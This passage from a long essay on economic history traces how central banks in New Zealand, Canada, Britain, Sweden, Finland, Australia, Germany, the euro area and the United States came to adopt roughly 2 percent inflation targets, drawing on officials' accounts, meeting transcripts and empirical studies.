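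Bollard cut the policy rate by 0.75 percentage points soon after he took office. Reddell thinks at least one of the cuts was reasonable at the time, but the bank had to reverse them, did so too slowly, and let core inflation, which filters out temporary price movements, rise above 3 percent over the next few years. He argues that the mistake would have been a little harder to make under the old target. Bollard said at the end of his term that the cuts had been unnecessary.

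### What happened to expectations

Lewis and McDermott (2016), in *New Zealand's experience with changing its inflation target*, tested Brash's prediction and found that numerical changes in the target moved inflation expectations immediately. They needed a way to combine surveys that ask different people about different periods. A forecast for next year mostly reflects the price of oil or the state of the economy, while one for ten years ahead reflects more of where people think the central bank will eventually bring inflation.

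Their solution was the Nelson–Siegel curve, a formula that economists normally use for interest rates on bonds of different lengths. Lewis (2016), in *Inflation expectations curve*, sets out the same method using 12 surveys, with horizons from one to ten years. In its simplest form, the inflation that people expect at a horizon of τ years is:

expected inflation = L + S·e^(−φτ) + B·φτ·e^(−φτ)

The researcher estimates L, S and B separately for each date, while φ is a constant that sets how fast the last two terms fade. S measures the gap between expectations for the near future and the long run, and B allows the curve to have a hump in the middle. As τ grows, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only L remains, so L is an estimate of long-run expectations, or of the inflation rate that forecasters believe the bank is actually aiming for. The curve missed the survey answers by 0.13 percentage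 points on average.

Lewis gives these averages for the periods between changes:

| Period | Target range | Midpoint | Long-run expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2002 | 0 to 3 percent | 1.5 percent | about 1.8 percent |
| 2002 to 2012 | 1 to 3 percent | 2 percent | about 2.5 percent |
| 2012 to early 2016 | 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on 2 | 2 percent | about 2.2 percent |

The target's midpoint rose by 0.5 percentage points in 2002, and long-run inflation expectations averaged about 0.7 points higher in the following decade. In one of the individual surveys, forecasts for ten years ahead rose from 1.81 to 2.37 percent.

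Reddell remembers it differently. He writes that survey measures of expectations did not rise immediately, which gave Bollard "a modest 'free lunch'", because he could stimulate the economy without people expecting more inflation right away. Ten-year averages cannot settle a disagreement about timing, and actual inflation was also high for much of that decade. Lewis and McDermott tested the timing with data from many surveys, so their result deserves more weight for long-run expectations. Reddell may have meant the shorter-term surveys that policymakers watch most closely.

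Neither account suggests that inflation expectations became unanchored. They stayed inside the new range, and one would hope for a rise of about half a point if forecasters believed the new target as much as the old one. The extra 0.2 points are less reassuring. Forecasters had apparently noticed that inflation tended to end up in the top half of whatever range the bank had.

### 2012: the midpoint

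That habit led to the third change. In September 2012 a new governor, Graeme Wheeler, and the finance minister, Bill English, kept the 1 to 3 percent range but added "a focus on keeping future average inflation near the 2 per cent target midpoint". McDermott and Williams say the aim was to anchor expectations more firmly at 2 percent. Unlike the earlier changes, this one addressed a problem that the bank's economists had identified and measured.

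Long-run expectations then fell to about 2.2 percent. The new wording may have helped, but Lewis's estimates show the decline starting from 2.5 percent in 2011, before it was signed. Inflation was also unusually low in New Zealand and many other countries during those years, which alone could have led forecasters to lower their numbers.

New Zealand started inflation targeting but took 22 years to make 2 percent the explicit centre of its target. Two percent, the original ceiling, had become the middle of the range in 2002, after one government raised the top and another raised the bottom. The foreign example ministers had in mind in 2002 was Australia's 2.5 percent, and the new midpoint was halfway between that and the old midpoint of 1.5 percent. In his account of the 2002 change, Reddell does not mention the countries that already aimed for 2 percent.

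### The cost of changing it

The changes did have a cost for lenders. If inflation averages 2 percent instead of 1.5, prices after ten years are about 5 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Someone who made a ten-year loan in 2001, expecting inflation to average the old midpoint of 1.5 percent, would have got back about 5 percent less in real terms than they expected. Borrowers would have gained the same amount.

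The system survived two increases in the target. In 2008 oil prices pushed inflation well above 3 percent just as the global financial crisis arrived, and the bank still cut its policy rate by 5.75 percentage points within a year. Long-term inflation expectations stayed within the target range. If the increases had convinced people that the government would accept any inflation rate, those expectations would probably have risen then.

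New Zealand changed its target under favourable conditions. Its law requires a new agreement with each governor, so a change could come at an expected time rather than during a crisis. There had been 13 agreements by 2017. The two increases in the midpoint were small, and the one in 2002 largely brought the target into line with the inflation people were already living with. A government that raised its target from 2 to 4 percent would be asking people to believe something quite different, and New Zealand's experience provides little evidence about whether they would.

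Changing the number also seems to have become less attractive over time. When the government ordered another inquiry in 2007, the parliamentary committee recommended leaving the agreement unchanged, partly because "continuity is an important part of this framework". The range has been 1 to 3 percent since 2002, though ministers still have regular opportunities to change it.

### Employment comes and goes

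Later governments changed the rules around the inflation target. In March 2018 a Labour-led government added employment to the agreement with a new governor, Adrian Orr, and then to the law. The bank had to support "maximum sustainable employment", which had no numerical target because officials thought no single indicator could capture it. A committee took over decisions that the governor had made alone, and a document called the remit replaced the Policy Targets Agreement. In December 2023 a National-led government removed the employment objective and made price stability the only economic goal again.

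The remit still requires inflation of 1 to 3 percent over the medium term, with a focus on the 2 percent midpoint. Inflation was 4.1 percent in the June quarter of 2026 and 3.7 percent in the September quarter, and the bank expected 4.4 percent in the December quarter, mostly because of fuel prices, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank holds cash rate at 2.75 pct* (2026). The committee voted 4 to 3 in October to leave the policy rate unchanged. Unemployment had reached 5.7 percent. In November the governor, Anna Breman, repeated that the goal was to return inflation to 2 percent over the medium term, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026). By early December bank economists were urging the committee to raise the rate to 3 percent before Christmas, according to interest.co.nz's *All economists want for Christmas is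 a 3% OCR* (2026).

In the 2026 election year, politicians argued again about the employment objective. Labour promised to restore it, and Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, also favoured its return, according to interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (2026). Economists told BusinessDesk that it would make little difference, in *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial*. The Alliance, by now a minor party, however, proposed changing the number. Its *Election 2026* (2026) called for a target of 3 percent within a range of 2 to 4. Coalition talks, which had produced the change of 1996, were only just beginning in late November.

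## Canada and Europe, 1991 to 2003: how 2 percent became the common number

Canada, the second country to adopt an inflation target, first set 2 percent as a step toward a lower rate, whereas New Zealand had set it as a ceiling. On 26 February 1991 the finance minister, Michael Wilson, and the governor of the Bank of Canada, John Crow, announced a path for consumer price inflation of 3 percent by the end of 1992, 2.5 percent by the middle of 1994 and 2 percent by the end of 1995. Each figure was the midpoint of a band two percentage points wide. According to the Bank of Canada's press release (1991), inflation would keep falling after 1995 until the country reached price stability, which research suggested was a rate "clearly below 2 per cent". Wilson and Crow left the exact figure open in case better evidence emerged, but the target has never gone below 2 percent.

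### How Canada got its path

Canada's central bank had targeted the money supply from 1975 to 1982, with no more success than other central banks. Crow became governor in 1987 and soon began campaigning for price stability, but he would not define it. In *The Case of Canada* (2013), he recalls telling the media that three percent was better than four, two better than three, and so on down to zero. He was also scornful of targets. *Part V. Canada* (1997), a companion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's history of New Zealand's policy, quotes him saying "Some target!" in 1989, when he complained that the target people suggested was almost always the inflation rate at the time.

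Wilson approached him in the autumn of 1990. The government was about to introduce a 7 percent goods and services tax, which would push up the price index by between 1.25 and 1.5 percent, and union leaders were claiming pay rises of 7 percent to compensate. Oil prices had also jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait. A published path for inflation might persuade people to treat these as one-off increases and leave them out of their wage claims. Murray, a former deputy governor, suggests in *Why the Bank of Canada sticks with 2 percent inflation target* that the government may also have wanted to act before a determined central bank aimed for zero inflation.

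The government had in mind a target of around 3 percent and a fairly short commitment. Crow writes that the minister's problem with the tax put the bank in a good position to bargain for lower numbers over a longer period. After "strenuous negotiations," Crow got 2 percent by 1995 and an agreement that this was not necessarily the final target. So neither side picked 2 percent as the best rate of inflation, since the government would have accepted a higher rate and the bank wanted a lower one.

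The Bank of Canada (1991) released a background note with the announcement. To illustrate the work behind "clearly below 2 per cent", the note cites a paper by the economist Pierre Fortin on whether Canada measured inflation correctly. Five years later, Fortin was the best-known advocate of raising the target to 3 percent.

### The halt at 2 percent

Inflation fell much faster than planned. It was 6.8 percent when Wilson and Crow announced the path, and for much of 1992 it was below the bottom of the band. Gordon Thiessen, Crow's deputy and successor, put this down mainly to a deeper recession than forecasters expected. In his lecture *The Canadian Experience with Targets for Inflation Control* (Bank of Canada, 1998), he doubted that the announcement had done much to change expectations at first.

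Canada's inflation had therefore already been below 2 percent when the country had to decide whether to aim for less than 2. A Liberal government took office in late 1993, a few months before Crow's term was due to end. According to *Credibility, Flexibility and Renewal* (Carter, Mendes and Schembri, 2018), Crow wanted a rate clearly below 2 percent after 1995, the new finance minister, Paul Martin, wanted to stay at 2, and the disagreement ruled out Crow's reappointment. The official version, which may also be true, was that Crow "was not a candidate for a second term".

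On 22 December 1993 the bank announced Thiessen's appointment and, in the same release, extended the 1 to 3 percent range to 1998. The joint statement from the government and the Bank of Canada (1993) gave two reasons for putting off a final choice. Canada had not had such low inflation for a long time and needed more experience of it, and the public needed time to adjust. The government and the bank promised to decide by 1998 what range was consistent with price stability.

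Crow later wrote that the new government had "expunged" the commitment to price stability. He was only half right. The 1993 statement mentions "price stability" three times, but it drops the words "clearly below 2 per cent". Without them, the government could promise price stability and still leave inflation at 2 percent forever. Crow also suspects that Martin, who disliked inflation targets, kept them because he had nothing else to tell Canada's creditors.

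### The argument before 1998

*Inflation Targets After 1998* (Wrobel 1997) set out the debate for members of Parliament. Crow, by then out of office, wanted Canada to lower inflation further. Economists who preferred to keep it where it was argued that lowering it by another point takes a lot of restraint when inflation is already low, and that workers who are unemployed for long enough may lose their skills. They also saw no benefit in letting inflation rise again, since that would not recover what had been lost in reducing it. The argument is reasonable, but it would support keeping almost any low rate that a country had already reached.

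Fortin based his case for a range of 2 to 4 percent on downward wage rigidity. Wrobel gives the example of a firm that has to cut its real labour costs by 5 percent while its workers become 1 percent more productive each year. A pay freeze cuts those costs by 4 percent if inflation is 3 percent, but by only 2 percent if inflation is 1 percent, and the firm has to make up the rest through layoffs. Fortin noted that Canada and the United States had employed the same share of adults before the recession, but only the United States had recovered. Inflation was close to 3 percent in the United States and about 1.5 percent in Canada, and he blamed the difference for the loss of more than 500,000 Canadian jobs.

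His data were weaker than they looked. Public employees accounted for about 60 percent of his wage settlements and 90 percent of the wage freezes, at a time when governments were cutting their deficits. A study of 5,000 American families found that 17 percent of workers took a cut in money wages in a given year, while only 7 percent had no change at all. If employers were unable to cut pay, one would expect far more workers to have had no change. The comparison between the two countries was also weak, because Canada's governments had cut spending sharply in the middle of the recovery and its companies were going through a restructuring that American companies had largely finished. With only two countries and so many differences between them, nobody could isolate the effect of one and a half points of inflation.

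In his lecture, Thiessen rejected Fortin's argument and two others for a higher target. He thought wages would become more flexible as people got used to low inflation. He was not very worried about the lower bound on interest rates, because deep recessions usually followed inflationary booms, which a good central bank would prevent, and because a falling Canadian dollar could stimulate the economy when interest rates could not. He also thought small, brief falls in prices were harmless.

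If Thiessen was right, Canada had little reason to aim as high as 2 percent. Bank of Canada studies put measurement bias at no more than 0.5 percentage points a year, so the arithmetic that gave New Zealand a central rate of 1 percent would have given Canada 0.5 percent. A slightly lower target would not have required much more disinflation either, because inflation had averaged 1.5 percent from late 1992 to early 1998, according to Carter and colleagues.

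Yet in February 1998 the government and the bank put off the decision again, until 2001. They explained in the Bank of Canada's *Inflation-Control Targets Extended* (1998) that the economy had been through a difficult period and that seeing how it performed in better times would help. The bank wrote in its report for that year that the extension "passed almost unnoticed".

In 2001 the Bank of Canada and the government extended the target for five more years and dropped the idea of eventually settling on a permanent one. They also replaced "price stability" with "low, stable and predictable inflation". The bank had by then studied wage rigidity and the lower bound on interest rates, and found that both had modest costs at 2 percent. This was evidence against a higher target but gave little reason not to go lower, and a lower target remained the main alternative in the bank's reviews until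 about 2011.

Each delay was defensible at the time. In 1993 the bank had very little experience of low inflation. But the better the economy did at 2 percent, the less anybody wanted to experiment. Murray says the good results "set a rather high bar for doing anything adventurous". People had also started to rely on the number, and in 1998 Thiessen saw signs that companies were using it in their long-range planning. Entrenchment, in which a number becomes hard to change because people and institutions have adjusted to it, had begun before Canada officially chose 2 percent.

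### Britain, Sweden and Finland lose their pegs

The next three countries adopted targets in a hurry. Britain belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), in which European governments kept their currencies within set bands against one another. In practice the German mark was the anchor, and a country with a poor inflation record could hope to benefit from Germany's reputation for low inflation. Membership became painful for countries in recession when Germany raised interest rates after reunification, because they had to keep their own rates high too. In September 1992 investors sold pounds faster than the Bank of England could buy them, and Britain left the ERM.

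The government needed a replacement within weeks. In October the chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced a target range of 1 to 4 percent for retail prices excluding mortgage interest, and said he wanted inflation in the lower half of the range by the end of the Parliament. Inflation on that measure was already close to 4 percent, the top of the range.

The lower half of the range ended at 2.5 percent, and in 1995 the British government restated its aim as 2.5 percent or less. In 1997 a new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and changed the target from an upper limit of 2.5 percent to exactly 2.5 percent, with misses below it treated as seriously as misses above.

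In December 2003, Britain lowered its inflation target from 2.5 percent to 2 percent, in line with other countries, and changed the index used to measure it. The government had been considering whether to join the euro and wanted figures it could compare with the rest of Europe. The new index, the British version of the harmonised index that European Union countries use, leaves out most of homeowners' housing costs and combines individual prices with a formula that tends to give a lower result. Inflation on this index usually ran at least half a percentage point below the old measure, so the new target was about as demanding as the old one, or slightly less so, and the inflation that British shoppers could expect hardly changed.

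Sweden and Finland had unilaterally tied their currencies to a basket of European ones, so no other central bank had to help defend the pegs. Neither country was in the ERM at the time, although Works in Progress counts them among those whose rates collapsed inside it. Finland abandoned its peg in September 1992. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, briefly raised one of its interest rates to 500 percent that month and kept its peg until November. In January 1993 it announced a target of 2 percent, plus or minus one point, to apply from 1995. Finland announced a 2 percent target with no band in February.

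Sweden's numbers look borrowed from Canada. Its midpoint and band were identical to Canada's for the end of 1995, and its target started the same year. A number already in use elsewhere would have appealed to a central bank that had just publicly lost its anchor. A higher number might have looked soft on inflation, and a lower one would have been harder to defend in a deep recession. This is an inference from the timing and the matching numbers, and the Riksbank could have reached 2 percent without looking at Canada.

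The adoption dates and targets in the table come from Sherwin and from the announcements, and the average inflation rates come from the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Six Years of Inflation Targeting* (1999).

| Country | Adopted | First target | Average inflation, decade before | Average inflation, adoption to about 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1988 | 0 to 2 percent | 11.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
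| Canada | February 1991 | 2 percent by end of 1995 | 5.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Britain | October 1992 | 1 to 4 percent | 5.2 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Sweden | January 1993 | 2 percent, plus or minus 1 | 6.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Finland | February 1993 | 2 percent | 5.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Australia | 1993 | 2 to 3 percent on average | 6.0 percent | 2.1 percent |

Finland spent its first six years well below its number and kept it anyway, until the euro replaced its currency.

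### Australia does without the theatre

Australia's target began with a remark, as New Zealand's had. In March 1993 Bernie Fraser, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, told a group of Sydney economists that the right degree of price stability was "a matter of judgement". He thought an average of 2 to 3 percent over a period of years would be a good outcome. Inflation had already been low for about two years.

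The bank adopted this target without a currency crisis, a new law or a contract with the minister, and the government did not formally endorse it until 1996. Fraser was wary of strict targets and observed that no country had yet reduced its inflation "by incantation". The bank thought of 2 to 3 percent as a wide centre, not a range with penalties on either side, and expected inflation to spend some time outside it over the business cycle.

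Many people doubted that this counted as a target. The organiser of a 1995 Bank of England conference on inflation targets told the Australians that he wasn't sure they had one but would give them the benefit of the doubt. Between 1993 and 1999, Australia's inflation averaged 2 to 2.25 percent, ranging from 1.4 to 3.3 percent, and its economy grew by 4.3 percent a year.

The Australian case suggests that neither the exact number nor the formalities around it were essential, but it doesn't show much more than that. The centre of Australia's target is only half a point above everybody else's, and no surge in world inflation tested it during those six years. Some of the growth came from earlier reforms that had made the economy more productive.

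### The German norm

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, used 2 percent before New Zealand did. From the mid-1970s it announced a target each year for growth in the money supply. To calculate it, the bank needed to put in a figure for inflation:

money growth = growth in the economy's capacity + inflation norm + trend growth in money holdings relative to spending

Suppose the economy can produce 2.5 percent more each year, and people's money holdings tend to grow half a percentage point faster than their spending. With an inflation norm of 2 percent, the money supply should grow by 5 percent a year.

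The Bundesbank at first called the inflation figure in its monetary calculations the "unavoidable" rise in prices. It lowered the figure in steps, from more than 4 percent in the mid-1970s to 2 percent by the mid-1980s. It kept the figure at 2 percent when prices fell slightly in 1986 and when they rose by more than 4 percent in 1992, after reunification. So 2 percent was the inflation rate the bank wanted, even if it appeared in public as one line in a calculation about money. *Part V. Canada* groups Germany with New Zealand and Canada as countries that moved only gradually towards their long-term inflation goals.

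This partly undermines the story that the 2 percent target began solely with Roger Douglas's television interview. New Zealand was the first to make inflation itself the public promise, with a named official answerable for it. But the idea that a respectable central bank could accept 2 percent inflation was older, and it came from Germany's Bundesbank, which had the best reputation of any central bank in Europe. There is no good evidence that the Bundesbank influenced New Zealand, but Europe might well have ended up at 2 percent even if Douglas had never given his interview.

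### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) was set up in 1998 to run the euro, under a treaty that made price stability its main aim but did not define it. In October 1998 the ECB's Governing Council defined price stability as a yearly increase in the harmonised consumer price index of "below 2%". The council said this was in line with the definitions that most national central banks in the euro area already used, and that the word "increase" excluded deflation, though it set no explicit floor.

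The ECB also kept part of the German method. It published a reference value of 4.5 percent for growth in the money supply, assuming that the economy's trend growth was 2 to 2.5 percent and that money holdings would grow 0.5 to 1 percent faster than spending. The midpoints of these ranges leave 1.5 percent for inflation, so in 1998 the ECB seems to have had about 1.5 percent in mind, and 2 percent was the limit.

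The ECB rejected the label "inflation targeting" because it watched both the money supply and a wide set of other economic indicators, which it called its two pillars. According to Murray (2010), it considered the term too narrow. The distinction probably made little difference to people negotiating wages.

In May 2003, after reviewing its strategy, the council said it would aim for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" over the medium term. This time it gave three reasons for the number. It wanted a margin against deflation, the index might overstate inflation, and inflation differed between member countries. If inflation averages 1 percent across the euro area, a country that runs 1.5 points below the average has falling prices, and its own central bank can no longer cut interest rates to help. A higher average makes this less likely.

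The council presented the change as a clarification, but in practice it moved the aim from somewhere below the 2 percent ceiling to just below it. In 2021 the ECB made 2 percent the centre of its target. New Zealand's 2 percent and Britain's 2.5 had also begun as ceilings and become centres. People remember the ceiling, and a central bank that begins to worry about deflation has little reason to keep inflation far below it.

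### How the idea and the number travelled

Conversations between central bankers spread the idea of a target more than the number itself. Mervyn King, who was chief economist of the Bank of England when Britain adopted its target, told Works in Progress that talking with Reserve Bank of New Zealand staff had certainly influenced the idea, but that "the details of implementation were home grown." Crow gives New Zealand a smaller role. He says the immediate cause of Canada's targets was the finance minister's request, though his bank consulted the New Zealanders, and in his own history he concedes that their example was all there was to go on. These accounts fit the numbers, since neither Canada's path nor Britain's range of 1 to 4 percent looks like a copy of New Zealand's 0 to 2 percent.

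In *Central Bank Independence*, Brash writes that Canada, Australia, Sweden and Britain copied New Zealand's model, in which politicians openly help to set the target and the central bank is free to pursue it. Australia is a poor example because its central bank announced the target alone. Britain is also a poor example, since ministers there went on setting interest rates until 1997. Canada is a better one, although it did not pass a new law.

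When Crow described his targets to other central bankers in Basel in March 1991, many of them could not see why a prudent central bank would risk its reputation on a promise it would probably break. Their doubts were reasonable. According to Works in Progress, simulations showed a 65 percent confidence interval for Canadian inflation that stretched well outside the target band. Opinions changed because inflation came down and mostly stayed down. By 1997 King could say that inflation targets had become "all the rage", as Quartz reports.

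The collapse of the pegs explains when Britain, Sweden and Finland adopted targets, but not why Canada or Australia did. *Part V. Canada* finds no obvious crisis behind Canada's decision. Thiessen and the Reserve Bank of Australia both noted that all the early adopters had a history of relatively high inflation and had failed at least once to control it by other means. Germany, Japan and the United States were more trusted to control inflation and felt less need to set a numerical target.

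Countries settled on the same number partly because inflation was falling across the rich world in the early 1990s, and about 2 percent was low enough to sound like price stability and high enough to reach. They also imitated one another to some extent. Fischer, who compared the first two adopters in 1993, wrote that both tentatively defined price stability as inflation of 0 to 2 percent. A finance ministry choosing its first target that year would have found 2 percent in New Zealand's range, Canada's target path and the Bundesbank's calculations. Each used the number for a different reason, but the ministry could easily have thought they agreed.

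Trade gave European countries a further reason to converge. If prices rise by 3 percent a year in one country and 2 percent in its neighbour, exporters in the first become less competitive unless its currency falls by about 1 percent a year. Countries that hoped to share a currency could not count on such a fall. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 also required candidates for the euro to keep inflation within 1.5 percentage points of the three best performers in the European Union, so a government that wanted to join could not comfortably choose 4 percent. Outside Europe this pressure was much weaker. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, but its currency floated, and the Federal Reserve had not announced a numerical target that Canada could match. In the late 1990s Canadian inflation was about a point lower than the American rate.

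## The United States and Japan, from 1995: late adoption of the same number

The Federal Reserve privately agreed on 2 percent in July 1996 and announced it in January 2012. For much of the time between, most of its policymakers said they would prefer 1.5 percent. The Bank of Japan adopted 2 percent a year after the Fed's announcement, under pressure from a new government, and did not say it had reached 2 percent until October 2026.

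### An even split

The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its regional banks, sets American interest rates. Since 1977 the law has required the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, without setting a numerical target for either.

In July 1994, when inflation was 2.8 percent, Thomas Melzer of the St. Louis Fed suggested that the committee announce a target range, or at least make clear that 3 percent was unacceptable. Other members doubted that the idea would work in practice, according to *The Origins of the 2 Percent Inflation Target* (Wells, 2024). Republicans then won control of Congress, and some wanted to make price stability the Fed's only goal. Greenspan expected questions about this, so he arranged a debate for January 1995 between Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, and Janet Yellen, who had been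 a governor for five months.

Broaddus argued that committing to a low inflation rate would give the Fed more freedom to cut interest rates in a slump. When a central bank cuts rates, people may conclude that it no longer cares much about inflation. If they know that it will bring inflation back to a stated rate, they have less reason to raise their expectations. Yellen replied that an inflation target would in practice make employment a secondary goal. If the Fed wanted a rule, she preferred one that responded to both inflation and output, which was how she thought the Bundesbank really behaved. Greenspan judged that the committee was evenly split, and it made no decision.

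### "Could you please put a number on that?"

The committee returned to the subject in July 1996, again because Congress might change the Fed's mandate. In an extract from the transcript published by Wrightson, a financial research firm, Greenspan asked Yellen whether long-run price stability was the right goal, and she asked him to define it. He gave his usual definition, in which inflation plays no part in people's decisions, and she asked for a number. "I would say the number is zero, if inflation is properly measured," he said. Yellen answered that with inflation "improperly measured", it would be a good idea to head slowly towards 2 percent.

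Greenspan and Yellen were closer than they sounded. By the Boskin commission's estimate of measurement bias, published five months later, Greenspan's zero would have been roughly 1 percent in the official figures, only about a point from Yellen's number.

She argued for that extra point because of wage rigidity. She thought inflation near zero might permanently reduce employment, and she did not read the law as clearly requiring the Fed to accept that. Greenspan suggested that she was really worried about the transition to stable prices, but she said she was talking about the ultimate objective.

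Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, thought even 2 percent was too high. He told the meeting (Jordan 1996) that a century of 2 percent inflation would reduce the dollar's purchasing power to 13 cents, and a century of 3 percent to 7 cents (the correct figure is about 5 cents). He expected most people to ask why the Fed should reduce the dollar's purchasing power at all.

The discussion ended in broad agreement, which included Broaddus and Yellen, that inflation should not rise above its current rate of about 3 percent and that the Fed should bring it down to 2 percent over time. The choice was better argued than New Zealand's, since Yellen had research on wages to support her case. It was also convenient, because members who wanted zero inflation could accept 2 percent as an interim target, as John Crow had in Canada, while Yellen could treat it as the final target.

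Greenspan then warned his colleagues that there would be trouble "if the 2 percent inflation figure gets out of this room". Two weeks later he told Congress in his prepared statement (Greenspan 1996, *Testimony, Greenspan*) that consumer prices excluding food and energy had risen at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the first half of the year. If he had also announced a goal of 2 percent, somebody would surely have asked how many jobs would be lost in lowering inflation by 0.8 points.

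Don Kohn, a senior Fed official who was in the room, gave Wells much the same explanation. If the Fed had a public target of 2 percent and inflation was 2.5 percent, people would ask why it was not creating unemployment to close the gap, and nobody wanted to be in that position. Kohn also thought that Greenspan disliked having his choices constrained. The committee preferred to wait for a recession or good luck to lower inflation and then keep it at the lower rate, a strategy economists call opportunistic disinflation.

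This worked quite well. On the Fed's preferred measure, excluding food and energy, inflation had run between 3.5 and 5 percent in the late 1980s and early 1990s. From the mid-1990s it was mostly between 1 and 2 percent. The United States thus brought inflation down to the level of the countries that had targets, without announcing one itself. It had an advantage that New Zealand lacked in 1988, because Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor, had already shown in the early 1980s that the Fed would accept a deep recession to defeat inflation.

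### The long wait

By February 2005 opinion on the committee had moved towards announcing a target. Eight participants favoured a range and three preferred a single number. Greenspan still resisted. He expected a political backlash, doubted the benefits and did not want to give up discretion, so the committee put the matter off.

Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, was a well-known supporter of inflation targets. He had co-written a 1999 book that recommended one for the United States, and in an October 2003 speech he had argued for a target of about 2 percent. He relied on studies of the lower bound on interest rates, which suggested that 2 percent was about the lowest inflation rate at which the risk of hitting the bound was acceptably small.

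At his confirmation hearing in November 2005, Bernanke presented the idea as a much smaller change. He called a target a "modest bit of additional transparency", fully consistent with what the Fed already did, and promised to consult Congress before acting. He had good reason to be careful. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, had argued in 2000 that a target would change the Fed's mandate and therefore need an act of Congress. Paul Sarbanes, a Democratic senator, suspected that it would draw attention away from employment. Bernanke answered both objections by saying that nothing would change, and the Fed kept to that answer until 2012.

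The committee also had to agree on a number. In March 2007 Bernanke asked its members what they wanted. Jeffrey Lacker, Broaddus's successor in Richmond, proposed 1 percent, plus or minus 1, with a two-year horizon. Yellen, by then president of the San Francisco Fed, proposed 1.5 percent within a range of 1 to 2, with no deadline. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed opposed any target because he saw no evidence that countries with targets had done better. Studies at the time largely supported him, though later ones found that countries with targets coped better with shocks.

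Bernanke then tried an indirect route. In October 2007 the committee began publishing its members' inflation forecasts for three years ahead instead of two. He hoped the final-year forecasts would cluster around a single number, which the public could treat as the target, but they did not. "We were all over the map," Lacker told Wells. The committee next asked members where inflation would settle after all current shocks had faded, assuming good policy. In January 2009 the answers still ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 percent.

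By then the financial crisis had given the committee two new reasons to want a target. Falling inflation was raising real interest rates when the Fed could hardly cut nominal ones, and the Fed's emergency lending and bond purchases might make people fear high inflation later. A public target could help with both problems. But the new Obama administration did not want to spend political capital on the issue, and Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House committee that oversees the Fed, would not support the change. In Bernanke's account, Frank understood the economics but thought that setting a target for inflation but not for employment during a recession would make it look as if the Fed did not care about jobs. The Fed's committee published the long-run forecasts and set aside the idea of a target for almost two years.

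The idea of a target came back in 2010 because inflation was falling again. Bernanke wanted to announce one alongside new bond purchases, so that people would see the purchases as part of a plan to bring inflation back up. He told colleagues that something like a break with past policy could improve expectations. The committee was divided, and in November it announced $600 billion of purchases without a target.

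A group of regional bank presidents drafted a statement in early 2011. That autumn, some members suggested promising to keep interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below a stated level. Even sceptics could see that giving a number for unemployment but not for inflation would confuse people. In November, 11 of the 14 participants who spoke favoured some kind of inflation target, and Bernanke asked Yellen to lead the drafting.

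### January 2012

The resulting statement said that 2 percent inflation, measured by the personal consumption expenditures index, was "most consistent over the longer run" with the Fed's legal mandate. The Fed declined to set a number for employment, on the grounds that forces outside monetary policy largely determine how many people can have jobs. One governor, Daniel Tarullo, abstained.

Many members had wanted a range, but Lacker gives two reasons why they settled on a single number. Some feared that a range would make the public think the Fed was indifferent to where inflation fell within it. Inflation was also below 2 percent at the time, and a target of exactly 2 made a stronger case for stimulus than a range of, for example, 1 to 2, because inflation of 1.5 percent would already fall within that range.

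Bernanke told the press that the statement did not indicate any change in how the Fed conducted policy. Tarullo had asked at the meeting how that could be so when Yellen was calling the document "momentous". His question was fair, because a central bank announces a target to bring people's expectations into line with what it intends, and a bank that also promises to carry on as before gives them little reason to revise their expectations. Market measures of expected inflation behaved much the same after January 2012 as they had before. Those expectations were already near 2 percent, so this is not much of a failure, but it makes the American announcement poor evidence that announcements change expectations.

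The drafters wanted the statement to last. According to Pendered's *The Fed and Inflation*, Yellen hoped committee members would still find its principles reasonable "over the years and even decades to come". The Fed has reaffirmed the number every year since, and kept it when revising the rest of the statement in 2020 and 2025.

### What the committee was really aiming at

Members stated their preferences only now and then, and some may have had tactical reasons for what they said. Adam Shapiro and Daniel Wilson, economists at the San Francisco Fed, looked for the inflation rate that made the committee least unhappy. In the standard model, a central bank suffers a "loss" that grows with the square of the distance between inflation and its target:

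loss = (inflation − target)² + other concerns

Nobody can observe this loss. Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, assumed that policymakers talk more gloomily when it is larger. For each member at each meeting from 2000 to 2011, they took the share of words that a specialised financial dictionary lists as negative and subtracted the share that it lists as positive. This gave them 1,676 scores. They compared the scores with the inflation forecasts that Fed staff had prepared for the same meetings, and allowed for the fact that some people are habitually gloomier than others. The equation they estimated was, in essence:

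negativity = speaker's usual tone + a × inflation² + b × inflation + other factors

If a is positive, the graph of negativity against inflation is U-shaped, and its lowest point, at −b/(2a), is the implied target. If a were 1 and b were −3, the committee's negativity would be lowest at 1.5 percent inflation.

All three versions gave a target below 2 percent. The simplest put it at about 1.25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.7. A V-shaped curve fitted slightly better and gave 1.4 percent. Members were also gloomy about the recession, so another version added economic growth and financial conditions, which raised the estimate to 1.55 percent.

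Counting words is a crude way to read a transcript. When research assistants read a tenth of the speeches and rated their tone, the correlation between their ratings and the dictionary's scores was only 0.40. Forecast inflation also rarely fell much below 1 percent in these years, so the data on the low side of the curve are thin. The result would be hard to trust if it stood alone, but the members' own words point the same way. In a companion article, *The Evolution of the FOMC’s Explicit Inflation Target* (2019), the two economists searched the transcripts for explicit preferences and found 58:

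| Preferred inflation rate | Statements, 2001 to 2012 |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 |
| 1.5 percent | 20 |
| 1.75 percent, or between 1.5 and 2 | 9 |
| 2 percent | 27 |

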